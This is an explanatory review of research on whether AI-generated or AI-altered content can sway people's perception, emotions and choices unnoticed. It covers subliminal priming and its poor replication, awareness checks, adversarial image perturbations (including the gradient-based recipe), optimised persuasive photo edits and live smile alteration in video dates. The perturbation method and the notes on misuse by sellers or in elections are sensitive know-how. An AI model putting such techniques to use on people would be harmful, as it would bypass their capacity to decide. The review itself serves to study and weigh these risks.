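# How AI Could Manipulate Emotion and Perception Unnoticed, and Who Might Misuse It

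## What it means to be influenced without noticing

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write messages, imitate voices, retouch faces in live video and decide which posts a person sees. Any of these can change what someone believes, feels or buys, sometimes without that person noticing. Psychologists and philosophers studied this kind of influence long before AI, in work on subliminal persuasion, priming and manipulation. AI adds the ability to produce new material for one person and adjust it as that person responds.

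In his short talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (December 2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein called targeted manipulation of people one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. He sometimes looks up to find that he has scrolled through Twitter for two hours, even though its algorithm only rearranges existing posts. He thought he "wouldn't stand a chance" against a system that used his online history to generate video, audio and text live for his particular brain. He expected that he would become as addicted or as outraged as the system made him, or buy whatever soda it named. He urged more worry about "manipulative superstimuli", which are stimuli designed to trigger a stronger response than anything in ordinary life.

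The experiment he presented was far more modest than the feared manipulation. Participants chose between two still images, and small computed changes made to fool machine-vision systems also biased their judgements, by 2 to 3 per cent at the setting he described. The experiment involved no live generation or personal data, and it did not measure addiction, outrage or buying. The talk connects this result to the larger fear by analogy. Engineers can steer artificial networks almost at will with such changes, and the human brain shares a little of that weakness, so stronger forms of control might transfer too. The analogy is a reason to look for evidence of stronger control in people, but this experiment does not provide that evidence.

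### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives the person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which they can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason about a choice, for instance by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, but manipulation can also work by playing on someone's feelings without saying anything untrue. Coercion is not persuasion, because it relies on threats or incentives that the person cannot realistically resist.

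Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. Good reasons can also lead to a bad result. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who accepts sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal but cannot know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They therefore distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. On most philosophical accounts, manipulation wrongs a person even if they end up no worse off, because it fails to respect their capacity to decide.

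Philosophers still disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential theory, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits common worries about technology well, but it has trouble with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people call manipulative even though they are hard to miss.

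An influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative. Someone who dresses up for an interview hopes to make a better impression than one day's clothes justify, and the interviewer may never realise that the clothes helped, but few people would call that manipulation. Whether an influence is manipulative and whether its target notices it are separate questions, so an experiment can answer one without answering the other.

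### Three ways of going unnoticed

A subliminal stimulus is too brief or too faint to perceive consciously. An everyday example is a self-help recording said to contain encouraging messages too quiet for the listener to make out.

An unnoticed alteration is an undetected change to something a person plainly sees or hears. For example, some phone cameras smooth the skin in portraits. A viewer sees the face clearly but is unlikely to spot the retouching without the original for comparison.

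In unrecognised influence, a person perceives an undisguised stimulus but does not realise that it is affecting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who describes an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate. Some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear this than when they hear that it has a 10 per cent fatality rate. They are unlikely to attribute their decision to the phrasing.

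Laboratory research on "unconscious processing" deals mostly with subliminal stimuli. Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, a set of recommendations worked out among 32 researchers, expressly leave aside cases where people see the stimulus and miss only its effect. Most of the evidence about AI concerns exactly those cases, along with unnoticed alterations: a chatbot's message is legible, and a retouched face is visible. The size of a subliminal effect therefore tells us little about how strongly a chatbot can move someone. The methods carry over much better, and so do the mistakes. (European Union law also restricts "subliminal" AI techniques, and a legal definition need not match the psychological one.)

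### Subliminal messages before AI

On 12 September 1957 a market researcher named James Vicary called a press conference. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he announced that for six weeks that summer he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" every five seconds onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, during showings of the film *Picnic*. He claimed that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5 per cent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 per cent. Accounts differ on the length of the flash. Scientific American gives three milliseconds, while Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history written for an advertising trade body, gives one three-thousandth of a second, about nine times shorter.

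Vicary never explained how he had controlled the experiment. In January 1958 he flashed the popcorn message before an audience of members of Congress, officials and reporters, according to First Things' *Eat Popcorn*, which takes the account from James Twitchell's history of American advertising. Five years after the press conference he admitted the whole thing had been a gimmick, but the story had already influenced legislation in several states. *Subliminal priming and persuasion* (Strahan, Spencer and Zanna, 2002) describes the experiment as a hoax to save a failing business, in which he never flashed anything.

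Strahan and colleagues describe a 1991 trial of subliminal self-help tapes sold to improve memory or self-esteem, in which neither kind had its advertised effect after a month of use. They also cite a 1992 review of more than 200 academic papers on subliminal processes, which found no clear evidence that subliminal messages influence attitudes or behaviour.

In masked priming, a computer flashes a word or picture for perhaps a sixtieth of a second, then immediately covers it with a meaningless pattern, which keeps the viewer from becoming aware of it. Strahan and colleagues asked 81 students to go without food and drink for three hours, then let half of them drink water. Every student then did a word task on a computer, during which words flashed up 26 times in all, for 16 milliseconds each. Some students were shown "thirst" and "dry", and others "pirate" and "won". The experimenters then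 left each student alone with two very sweet drinks. Those shown the thirst words drank more, though they did not rate themselves as thirstier. The difference came mostly from the students who were still thirsty.

The finding that priming needs an existing thirst is statistically weak. Each of the four groups had about 20 students, and the direct test of whether priming worked differently on thirsty and sated students was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), although a planned comparison of the thirsty, thirst-primed group with everyone else was. Other laboratories found the same pattern. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) found that subliminal smiles led thirsty people to pour and drink more, with no change in their reported feelings. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" 25 times and then offered an on-screen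 choice between that drink and a mineral water. The flashes raised the share choosing Lipton Ice, again only among the thirsty.

For a yes-or-no outcome like that choice, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. *Are we Lovin' It*, a trial of food advertising, based its sample size on the work of Karremans and colleagues, and assumed that 30 per cent of unexposed people and 54 per cent of exposed people would show the outcome. The odds are then 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, without exposure, and 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17, with it. Dividing 1.17 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. On these figures, exposed people are 1.8 times as likely to choose the brand (54 per cent against 30 per cent), but readers of headlines often confuse this number with the odds ratio.

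Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, tested fatigue instead of thirst. They hid a logo in a computer game by flashing it for 10 milliseconds at a time, and between rounds offered players dextrose pills from two bowls, one of which carried that logo. Only tired players ate more from the bowl with the flashed logo. The experimenters had invented the brands, so nobody already had a favourite. Across all these studies, the flashes at most steered people toward one way of satisfying a want they already had.

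Cohen's d is the usual measure of effect size for outcomes on a scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within the groups. In the online study *Who does Red Bull give wings to*, people shown a subliminal "Red Bull" rated their wish to drink it at 3.41 on average, against 2.57 for people shown a scrambled version of the name. The standard deviations were 2.36 and 2.00, or about 2.19 combined, so d is 0.84/2.19, or about 0.38. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.38, a randomly picked person from the exposed group would outscore one from the other group about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

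Such effects are also brief and easy to disrupt. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* found that a masked logo could still speed up the sorting of related words just over five seconds later, but described long-term effects as "subject to great doubt". The British Psychological Society reported an experiment by Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues in which 17-millisecond flashes of a drink's name influenced thirsty students' choices unless the experimenters had warned them that a subliminal message was coming.

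Replication has weakened the case further. *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, a 2024 conference presentation by Huestegge, describes two attempts to reproduce the brand-priming result. The first, with 230 people, found some hints of an effect. The second, which maximized the thirst of its 146 participants, found none.

Priming with visible words, where people see the words but don't recognise their influence, has also replicated poorly. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) puts the original effects at d = 1.04 and 0.79, from two studies of 30 people each. A 1998 repeat found effects of 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant, and a better-known attempt in 2012 failed to reproduce the slowing. Very large effects from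 very small samples deserve suspicion, whether or not participants could see the stimulus.

### What a sound measurement needs

Vicary's story lacks the most basic requirement, a control condition. Popcorn sales vary with the weather, the film and the crowd, so only a comparison with similar audiences who saw no flashes could have isolated the effect of the messages. The comparison also needs to be chosen carefully. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a control group that reads information cards on the same topic that the other participants discuss with a chatbot, which helps separate the effect of the conversation from that of reading one-sided information.

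The outcome measured also has to matter. Rating how much one would like a drink, or choosing between two drinks on a screen, takes little commitment, so Bermeitinger and colleagues counted the pills participants actually ate. A follow-up then shows whether any effect lasts. Most priming experiments measure behaviour within the same session, often minutes after the last flash, so even a solid positive result is not evidence of an effect the next day.

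The last requirement is an awareness check, which tests whether participants detected the stimulus, the alteration or its influence. The simplest version is to wait and see whether anyone mentions it. Silence is weak evidence that nobody noticed, because participants may have half-seen something and thought it irrelevant, forgotten it by the end, or preferred not to look suspicious of the experimenter.

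Asking directly is better but still leaves what psychologists call the criterion problem. Two people can have the same faint experience, and only the less cautious one will report seeing something. Stockart and colleagues therefore recommend combining subjective reports with an objective test, in which participants must pick an answer even if they feel they are guessing. They also recommend catch trials, in which no stimulus appears, to measure how often people report seeing something that wasn't there. The test question should be about the feature thought to cause the effect. If an experiment depends on whether a hidden face is smiling, asking whether the face is male or female could make people who saw the smile look unaware of it.

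Strahan and colleagues ran an objective test of this kind. They showed 46 other students the same flashes and asked them to pick the hidden word from four options, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Students picked the thirst words 24.6 per cent of the time when the words had appeared and 26.1 per cent when they had not. This is better evidence that the words went unnoticed by those 46 students than by the 81 who did the drinking. Bermeitinger and colleagues, who tested their own players, point out that some people in other studies could identify words flashed for just 17 milliseconds.

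Experimenters can adapt the check to the other two kinds of unnoticed influence. For an alteration, they can ask participants to tell altered from unaltered versions. For unrecognised influence there is nothing to detect, so experimenters have to ask participants what they think influenced them and compare the answers with the measured difference from the control group.

A null result on an awareness check can mislead if the test was too weak. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a pooled analysis of 67 experiments on learning to find objects in repeated layouts. Each experiment had found no significant awareness, but the pooled data showed a small but clear amount (d = 0.16). The average test had a statistical power of about 0.2, so it would miss real awareness roughly four times in five. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* (July 2026) proposes two group-level tests that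 are more likely to detect awareness.

### Why picking out "unaware" participants misleads

David Shanks, a psychologist at University College London, argues that when a check shows some participants noticed the stimulus, dropping them and analysing the rest can create false evidence of unconscious influence. The Red Bull study dropped the people who reported seeing the brand name.

His reason is regression to the mean. Every awareness score combines what the person really perceived with some luck. A group picked for very low scores will contain many people who were merely unlucky on the test, and their bad luck does not follow them to the other task. Measuring both scores in standard deviations from the group average (written z), the expected result is

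z(performance) = r × z(awareness)

where r is the correlation between the two scores. Suppose r is 0.28, and take the quarter of participants with the lowest awareness, who average 1.3 standard deviations below the mean. Their expected performance is only 0.36 below the mean. If the group as a whole shows a strong effect, these "unaware" people will usually show a good part of it.

Shanks illustrated this with 200 simulated people. Each person's task score and awareness score came from the same single store of knowledge, plus separate random errors. The simulation contained no unconscious process. Even so, the people who scored zero or less on awareness averaged 64 on the task, where zero would mean no effect. The average for everyone was 101. An awareness test no better than a coin toss would label about half the participants "unaware", and on average that half would show the full effect.

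He also checked the argument on real data. Forty people had searched for a letter T among many Ls and had become faster on layouts that repeated. They were then tested on which quarter of the screen the T belonged in, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. In the first half of the test, 14 people scored at or below chance. They seemed to have learned without awareness, because their searches had sped up by 116 milliseconds, against 81 for the whole group. But in the second half, nine of the 14 did better, only two did worse, and their average was no longer at chance, which shows that many of them had known something about the T's location all along.

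None of this disproves unconscious influence. A sample may well include people who are truly unaware, but Shanks argues that selecting them afterwards cannot show it. The size of the distortion is disputed. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, argue from their own simulations that Shanks overestimates it, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* defends his case against theirs. Stockart and colleagues, including Shanks, do not forbid selecting participants afterwards, but call it essential that researchers explain why misclassified participants could not have produced their result. Shanks recommends measuring awareness twice, independently, and using one score to choose the participants and the other to estimate how much they noticed.

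## Images altered to fool machines that also sway people

The experiment Sohl-Dickstein presented in his talk grew out of a security problem in machine vision. An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image that makes a machine-vision system misclassify it. In the best-known example, a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a panda makes a neural network label it a gibbon, while people still see a panda. Such errors seemed to show that machines and people recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. Since 2018, several groups have tested whether these alterations also influence people.

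### Making an adversarial perturbation

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A classifier is a network that takes in these numbers and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "vase", "cat" and "truck". Suppose someone has a photograph of a vase and wants the classifier to label it a cat. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used a standard method that repeats four steps:

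1. Run the photograph through the classifier and read off the probability of "cat", which starts very low.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower that probability.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that makes "cat" more probable.
4. Pull back any value that has moved further than a set limit, called epsilon (ε), from where it began.

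In symbols, each round turns the current image Xᵢ₋₁ into

Xᵢ = clip( Xᵢ₋₁ + α × sign(∇ log P(cat | Xᵢ₋₁)), X − ε, X + ε )

where X is the original photograph, α is the step size and "clip" enforces the limit. This is gradient descent on the classifier's error, with "cat" as the desired answer. If ε is 2, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 118 to 122. Each change is tiny, but an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and the method pushes all of them towards the same answer.

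The method needs access to the classifier's internal workings, which nobody has for a human brain. Attackers who lack this access to a company's private model can work from a different network instead, because a perturbation made for one network often fools others too. It is more likely to transfer if it fools several networks at once, since it then can't depend on the quirks of one. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore computed their perturbations against an ensemble of ten networks. They also put a simulated retina in front of each network, which blurs the image away from its centre much as the eye does, so that the method could not rely on fine detail that people would not see.

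Their only evidence that simulating the retina and using an ensemble of networks mattered for people was a single picture of a cat, altered to resemble a dog. The cat looked less like a dog when they left out the simulated retina or used fewer networks. Veerabadran and colleagues later found that the simulated retina was not essential, and could not detect a reliably strong benefit from it. The evidence for using an ensemble still comes mostly from how perturbations transfer between machines.

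### The first tests on people

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns. Participants pressed a button to say which of two animals or vegetables they had seen, for example a cat or a dog. The short display made people err often enough to reveal small changes in accuracy. It also left little time for feedback between the brain's visual areas, a process the networks lacked. Alterations to the photographs were limited to ε = 32, which was large enough for people to notice.

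People might make more mistakes simply because a perturbed picture is noisier, so as a control the experimenters turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. This keeps the amount of noise but breaks its match with the picture. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the proper perturbation than with the upside-down one (95 per cent confidence interval; Cohen's d = 0.66). Veerabadran and colleagues report the same data as their Experiment 1, so the two papers count as one result here.

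Another test in the 2018 paper gives better evidence that the perturbations push people towards a particular answer. Participants chose between "cat" and "dog" for a photograph that showed neither, such as one of an aeroplane. The experimenters had perturbed the photograph towards one of the two answers at ε = 40, and people chose that answer more than half the time. The same happened when the choice was between "spider" and "snake" or between "broccoli" and "cabbage".

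The effect depended heavily on people having little time to look. In the talk *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) showed a perturbed image of a spider that about 70 per cent of participants had taken for a snake when it was displayed briefly, and remarked that nobody would call it a snake after a proper look. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task with no time limit, people still made somewhat more errors with the actual perturbation (13.5 per cent) than with the control (8.9 per cent). The researchers concede that some of the original effect may have come from perturbations covering the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

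In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people time to look at the images. In five of their eight experiments, they showed participants abstract patterns or coloured static that a network had labelled as familiar objects, and told them to "think like a machine" and guess the label. When 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one for 48 patterns, they picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time. When participants chose from all 48 labels, 88 per cent of them matched the network more often than chance would predict.

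Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed those data and reached a much less striking conclusion. Chance in the 48-label task is about 2 per cent, so a participant who matched the network on just two images counted as agreeing with it. The average participant matched it on about 10 per cent of images. Across the two versions of the task, none of the 335 participants matched it on half the images.

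They then ran their own experiments. One of the patterns was a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" with more than 99 per cent confidence. They offered people "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, all of which can also contain an orange curve. Over ten such images, people chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8 per cent of the time. People had apparently been using colour and rough shape to rule out bad answers, which takes much less than seeing what the network had detected. Agreement also depended on which images were used, and for one set it was below chance.

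### Two versions of the same photograph

In Experiments 2 to 4, Veerabadran and colleagues dropped the time limit and reduced the perturbations to between 2 and 16 levels. Online participants viewed two altered versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked, then chose the one that looked more like a named category. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not choose based on the object itself. The table uses cats as its example, but other participants judged dogs, birds, bottles and several other categories.

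| Experiment | Photograph | The two versions | People | Chose the version the networks favoured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat | One pushed towards "cat", one pushed away from it | 389 | 53–55% |
| 3 | Something else | One pushed towards "cat", one with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 55–57% |
| 4 | Something else | One pushed towards "cat", one pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

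The bias was above chance (50 per cent) for each of the four categories or category pairs in all three experiments. It grew modestly with ε, and in Experiments 3 and 4 it grew more steeply for some categories than for others. At ε = 2 the bias was still statistically reliable, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2. In Experiment 4, people at this setting chose the predicted image 52 per cent of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3 per cent of the time.

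Each design has a weakness that another covers. In Experiment 2, the perturbation might make a cat more cat-like by sharpening the picture. Mirroring the perturbation in Experiment 3 keeps the amount of noise equal, but people might still choose whichever picture looks more distorted. The perturbed pictures did look more distorted than the mirrored ones, although a control experiment indicated that people were not choosing on that basis. Experiment 4 deals with both problems by asking "which is more cat-like?" and "which is more truck-like?" about the same pair. If people were just picking the sharper or noisier picture, they would give the same answer to both questions, and they did not.

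The 2023 paper answers part of the criticism from Dujmović and colleagues. It uses ordinary photographs, reports average choice rates instead of counting people who beat chance, and finds no sign in Experiment 4 that a few unusual images produced the result. It is less successful in addressing their point that agreement shrinks when the alternatives resemble each other. Every pair of categories in Experiment 4 matched an animal with an object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. A vaguely furry texture could therefore be enough to choose correctly. In his talk, Elsayed described an earlier version that paired "cat" with "dog", where the agreement between people and networks was small and not very reliable. He suggested that this was because the two animals share too many features.

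The networks were also poor at predicting which images would work on people. Across images, the correlation between human bias and an outside network's bias ranged from 0.13 to 0.29.

Shape seems to account for some of the effect. Convolutional networks build up an image from small neighbouring patches, while self-attention networks can relate distant parts of it directly and rely more on shape, as people do. In their fifth experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues asked 396 people to compare images perturbed using each type of network, at ε = 16 and with the same target category. People chose the self-attention version as the better match for the category 60 to 63 per cent of the time. Its perturbations contained more edges, many of them along the outlines of objects in the photograph, and people tended to prefer the image with stronger edges (a correlation of 0.16). The apparently random noise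 may therefore contain faint outlines of the target.

### What a three-point bias amounts to

Suppose people pick the "cat-like" image 53 per cent of the time instead of 50. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an experimenter needs roughly

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47))² / (0.53 − 0.50)² ≈ 2,180 trials.

Each participant in the 2023 experiments completed 104 trials, eight of which were attention checks with an obvious answer. At 96 useful trials each, 2,180 trials would take about 23 people. The true number is higher because the effect varies between people and between images. Detecting a rate of 52 per cent, as in Experiment 4 at the smallest setting, would take about 4,900 trials.

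The bias is hard to detect in a single viewer. Over 96 trials, the perturbation adds about three "correct" choices to the 48 expected by chance, while luck alone typically shifts that count by about five in either direction.

If a million people each made one such choice, about 530,000 would pick the favoured image instead of 500,000. Chance would typically move that total by about 500, so the extra 30,000 would be unmistakable. Veerabadran and colleagues argue that an effect too weak to matter for any individual can be reliable across a population, and that software can produce the images automatically.

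The figure of 30,000 assumes that everyone starts out undecided. A rise from 50 to 53 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.13. If the same factor applied to a choice that only 5 per cent of people would otherwise make, their share would rise to about 5.6 per cent, or 6,000 extra people in a million. No experiment has tested whether the factor applies when people already have a preference. The calculation also assumes that the bias persists outside a task that asks people to look for cats.

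### From "more cat-like" to manipulation

Participants in the paired experiments never mistook a vase for a cat. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) explain in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that neither picture looked anything like a cat, and that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single images and asked what they depicted, people made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. The bias appeared only when participants had to choose and had no other basis for choosing. Everyday decisions are seldom like that. A shopper comparing two kettles, for example, can consider the price, the reviews and the kettles themselves.

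It is also unclear how well hidden the alterations were, since participants' feeling that they were guessing is only a subjective report. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI models that handle both images and text, gives a rough idea of what an objective test might find. In its experiment, people labelled pictures as perturbed or clean. They caught 42 per cent of the perturbed pictures at ε = 16 and 27.4 per cent at ε = 8, where they also mislabelled more of the clean ones. These perturbations came from a different method, but the figures suggest that even a suspicious viewer would miss many alterations of this size.

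To manipulate people, an altered image must also affect something that matters. Elsayed and colleagues warned in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the person look more or less trustworthy and so affect an election. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues still treated this as an open question. Their results suggest that a perturbation might make a politician look slightly more cat-like, but they did not measure trust, liking, emotion or any decision with consequences. They support their concern by citing research on priming, including work by John Bargh, whose best-known finding has replicated poorly.

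A misuser would face few technical obstacles but lacks evidence that the technique would achieve anything useful. The method requires only control over an image the viewer will see, not information about the viewer or access to their device. Veerabadran and colleagues also designed their perturbations to keep working when rotated, shifted or shrunk to half size, because their online participants had different screens and sat at different distances.

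### Larger changes from robust networks

Images altered using a different kind of network can change what people report seeing. Engineers make a network "robust" by training it on images altered to fool it, until small changes no longer fool it easily. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to compute changes to images and tested the altered images on 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds with no masking pattern afterwards, and participants then chose from nine animal categories.

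At the largest setting in the main tests, about 90 per cent of answers no longer named the original animal. When the experimenters aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Perturbations from standard networks did not steer people towards the target category. This need not contradict the paired experiments, because comparing two versions of a picture can reveal a much weaker influence than naming a single picture, where the original object dominates. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found a similar contrast between robust and standard networks using brain scans.

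Gaziv and colleagues used perturbations that were larger than ε = 2 but not enormous. They limited the total change across the image instead of the change to each pixel. Their limit was 30, on a scale where two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Moving every colour value by 16 levels, the most the paired experiments allowed, would come to about 24 on this scale. But a limit on the total lets the method concentrate its changes in one part of the picture and draw a recognisable snout or wing there.

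This makes it debatable whether the viewers were fooled. If the perturbation adds visible dog features to a picture of a crab, a person who answers "dog" may be describing the new picture accurately. Even when the starting image was random noise, people named the target 70 per cent of the time, so the perturbation alone can supply much of what people recognise. The experiment measured what people saw and did not establish that the alteration went unnoticed. Gaziv and colleagues nonetheless warned that such knowledge could help malicious actors disrupt people's perception subtly and without consent. The images are also quick to make, as a single processor produced 100 within five minutes.

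The same technique can help people. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust network to exaggerate the features that distinguish moth species, skin lesions and colon tissue samples. They showed novices easy, enhanced images first and gradually moved to harder, less altered ones. On unaltered test images, these learners beat chance by a margin 33 to 72 per cent larger than a control group's. Although the gain came from the enhancement and the ordering together, it shows that training with altered images can change how people later judge unaltered ones.

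### Tests on emotion and preference

No published experiment appears to have tested whether hidden pixel changes affect trust, preference or felt emotion. The closest studies use images that AI has generated or visibly edited.

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated faces that a neural network placed on the border between two emotions, such as fear and anger. They analysed 22,450 answers from 66 people, who saw each face for 200 milliseconds and chose among six emotions. For nearly 80 per cent of the faces, more than 60 per cent of answers named one of the two intended emotions, compared with the third expected from random guessing. The study measured which emotion people read in a face, not what they felt themselves.

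*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment with images tailored to individuals. The researchers had 18 people each identify 500 ambiguous handwritten digits, then adjusted a separate network to imitate each person's answers. They used these networks to generate new digits for pairs of participants, intending one person to see, say, a 3 and the other a 7. The share of images on which the two people split between the intended digits rose by only about 3 per cent. Among those splits, the share in which each person gave the answer meant for them rose by about 12 per cent. The experiment carried out one cycle of a closed loop, in which a system repeatedly measures a person's reaction and adjusts what it shows them. It achieved a small gain on digits that were already ambiguous, after hundreds of answers from each person.

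Visible edits have had much larger effects on preference. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) started with photographs of products, houses and hotels, and with computer-generated pictures of job candidates. Over many rounds, an AI judge compared versions of each picture, a language model turned the judge's comments into editing instructions, and an image generator applied them. In experiments with 154 people, the original pictures won about 30 per cent of their comparisons and the final versions won 62 to 68 per cent.

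Most of that gain needed no optimisation. A single request to make the picture more appealing produced versions that won 56 to 62 per cent of the time, and only one of the three optimisation methods gave a statistically significant improvement on this. The edits included warm lighting, plants and better furniture in hotel rooms, and business clothes on job candidates. Some of these would be good reasons to prefer a hotel if they were real, so the influence comes partly from misrepresenting what is on offer. A customer who sees only the edited photograph can see the furniture but cannot tell that software added it. For a dishonest seller, such edits are far more effective than hidden noise, and they need only an ordinary image editor. Cherep and colleagues also tried a defence in which a model evens out the lighting, background and other incidental features of two pictures before anyone compares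 them. After three passes, people chose the optimised pictures less often.

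## Smiles secretly altered during video calls

Software can change a person's face in a live video call without either caller knowing. In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) used such software during real speed dates to change how much each person seemed to smile, then asked the daters how much they wanted to meet again. Unlike the work on hidden pixel changes, this experiment tested whether an unnoticed alteration can affect feelings towards another person.

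### The speed-dating experiment

The researchers recruited 31 single heterosexual people, 15 men and 16 women, aged 20 to 27. All of them wanted to take part in a real speed-dating event and could contact their partners afterwards. They came in groups of eight, and each man talked to each woman in his group by video for four minutes, about anything they liked. One woman didn't turn up, which left 60 dates.

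The video ran through DuckSoup, a calling platform built for such experiments. Its server alters each person's picture and sound before sending them to the other person's web browser (Arias-Sarah, *DuckSoup*, 2023). To change a smile, the software tracks features such as the mouth, reshapes them according to a preset model, and redraws the skin to fit. It added or removed the same amount of smile throughout a date, whether the person was talking, listening or already smiling. An experimenter adjusted the strength at the start so that the effect was "subtle but visible". Participants saw their partner's altered face but never their own.

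Each participant went on four dates, one in each condition: both smiles raised, both lowered, their own raised and their partner's lowered, and the reverse. Before each date, participants looked at a photograph of the partner and answered four questions on seven-point scales. They predicted whether the partner would want to see them again, whether they would want to see the partner again, and how good the conversation would be. They also rated how much the partner was smiling. After the date, they answered the same questions about what had happened, and the researchers analysed how their answers had changed.

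Some people like almost everyone they meet, and almost everyone likes some people. To separate these tendencies from the effect of a particular date, the researchers split each score into parts:

X(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + γ(AB) + ε

Here X is person A's score for person B, μ is the average of all scores, α is A's general tendency to give high or low scores, and β is B's tendency to receive them. The rest is γ, A's particular response to B, and ε, random error. Suppose a woman's rating of a man rises by 2 points after their date. If the average rise is 0.5 points, her ratings usually rise by 0.5 more than average, and ratings of him usually rise by 0.4 more than average, then the remaining 0.6 points are specific to this date. The researchers compared these remainders across the four combinations.

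### What changed and what did not

Participants thought their partner liked them more when the software had raised that partner's smile than when it had lowered it. The difference was 0.33 points on the seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.13, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.58. Changes to participants' own smiles had no significant effect on this rating.

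Attraction depended on how the software altered both smiles. Participants most wanted to see each other again when it had raised both, significantly more than in the mismatched dates (Cohen's d above 0.55). Raising the partner's smile had only a borderline effect when averaged across the alterations to the participant's own smile (p = 0.05).

Conversations also got better ratings when the software altered both people's smiles in the same direction. Even dates with two lowered smiles scored significantly higher for conversation quality than mismatched ones (d above 0.5), which a simple preference for smiling partners cannot explain.

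Participants could not see their own altered smile, so it could affect their ratings only by changing how their partner, who did see it, behaved. In the recordings, the researchers found no sign that people copied the altered smiles they saw. They did find a change in synchrony, meaning how closely two people's happy expressions rose and fell together within about five seconds. The synchrony score was 0.12 lower when both smiles were raised than when both were lowered. This was surprising because attraction was highest when both were raised, and earlier research had linked synchrony to cooperation and well-being. The woman's altered smile accounted for the change, and altering the man's had no significant effect. The pattern also appeared in recordings of the unaltered faces, so it reflected how people really behaved. The researchers suggest that people may try harder to build rapport with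 someone who looks less friendly.

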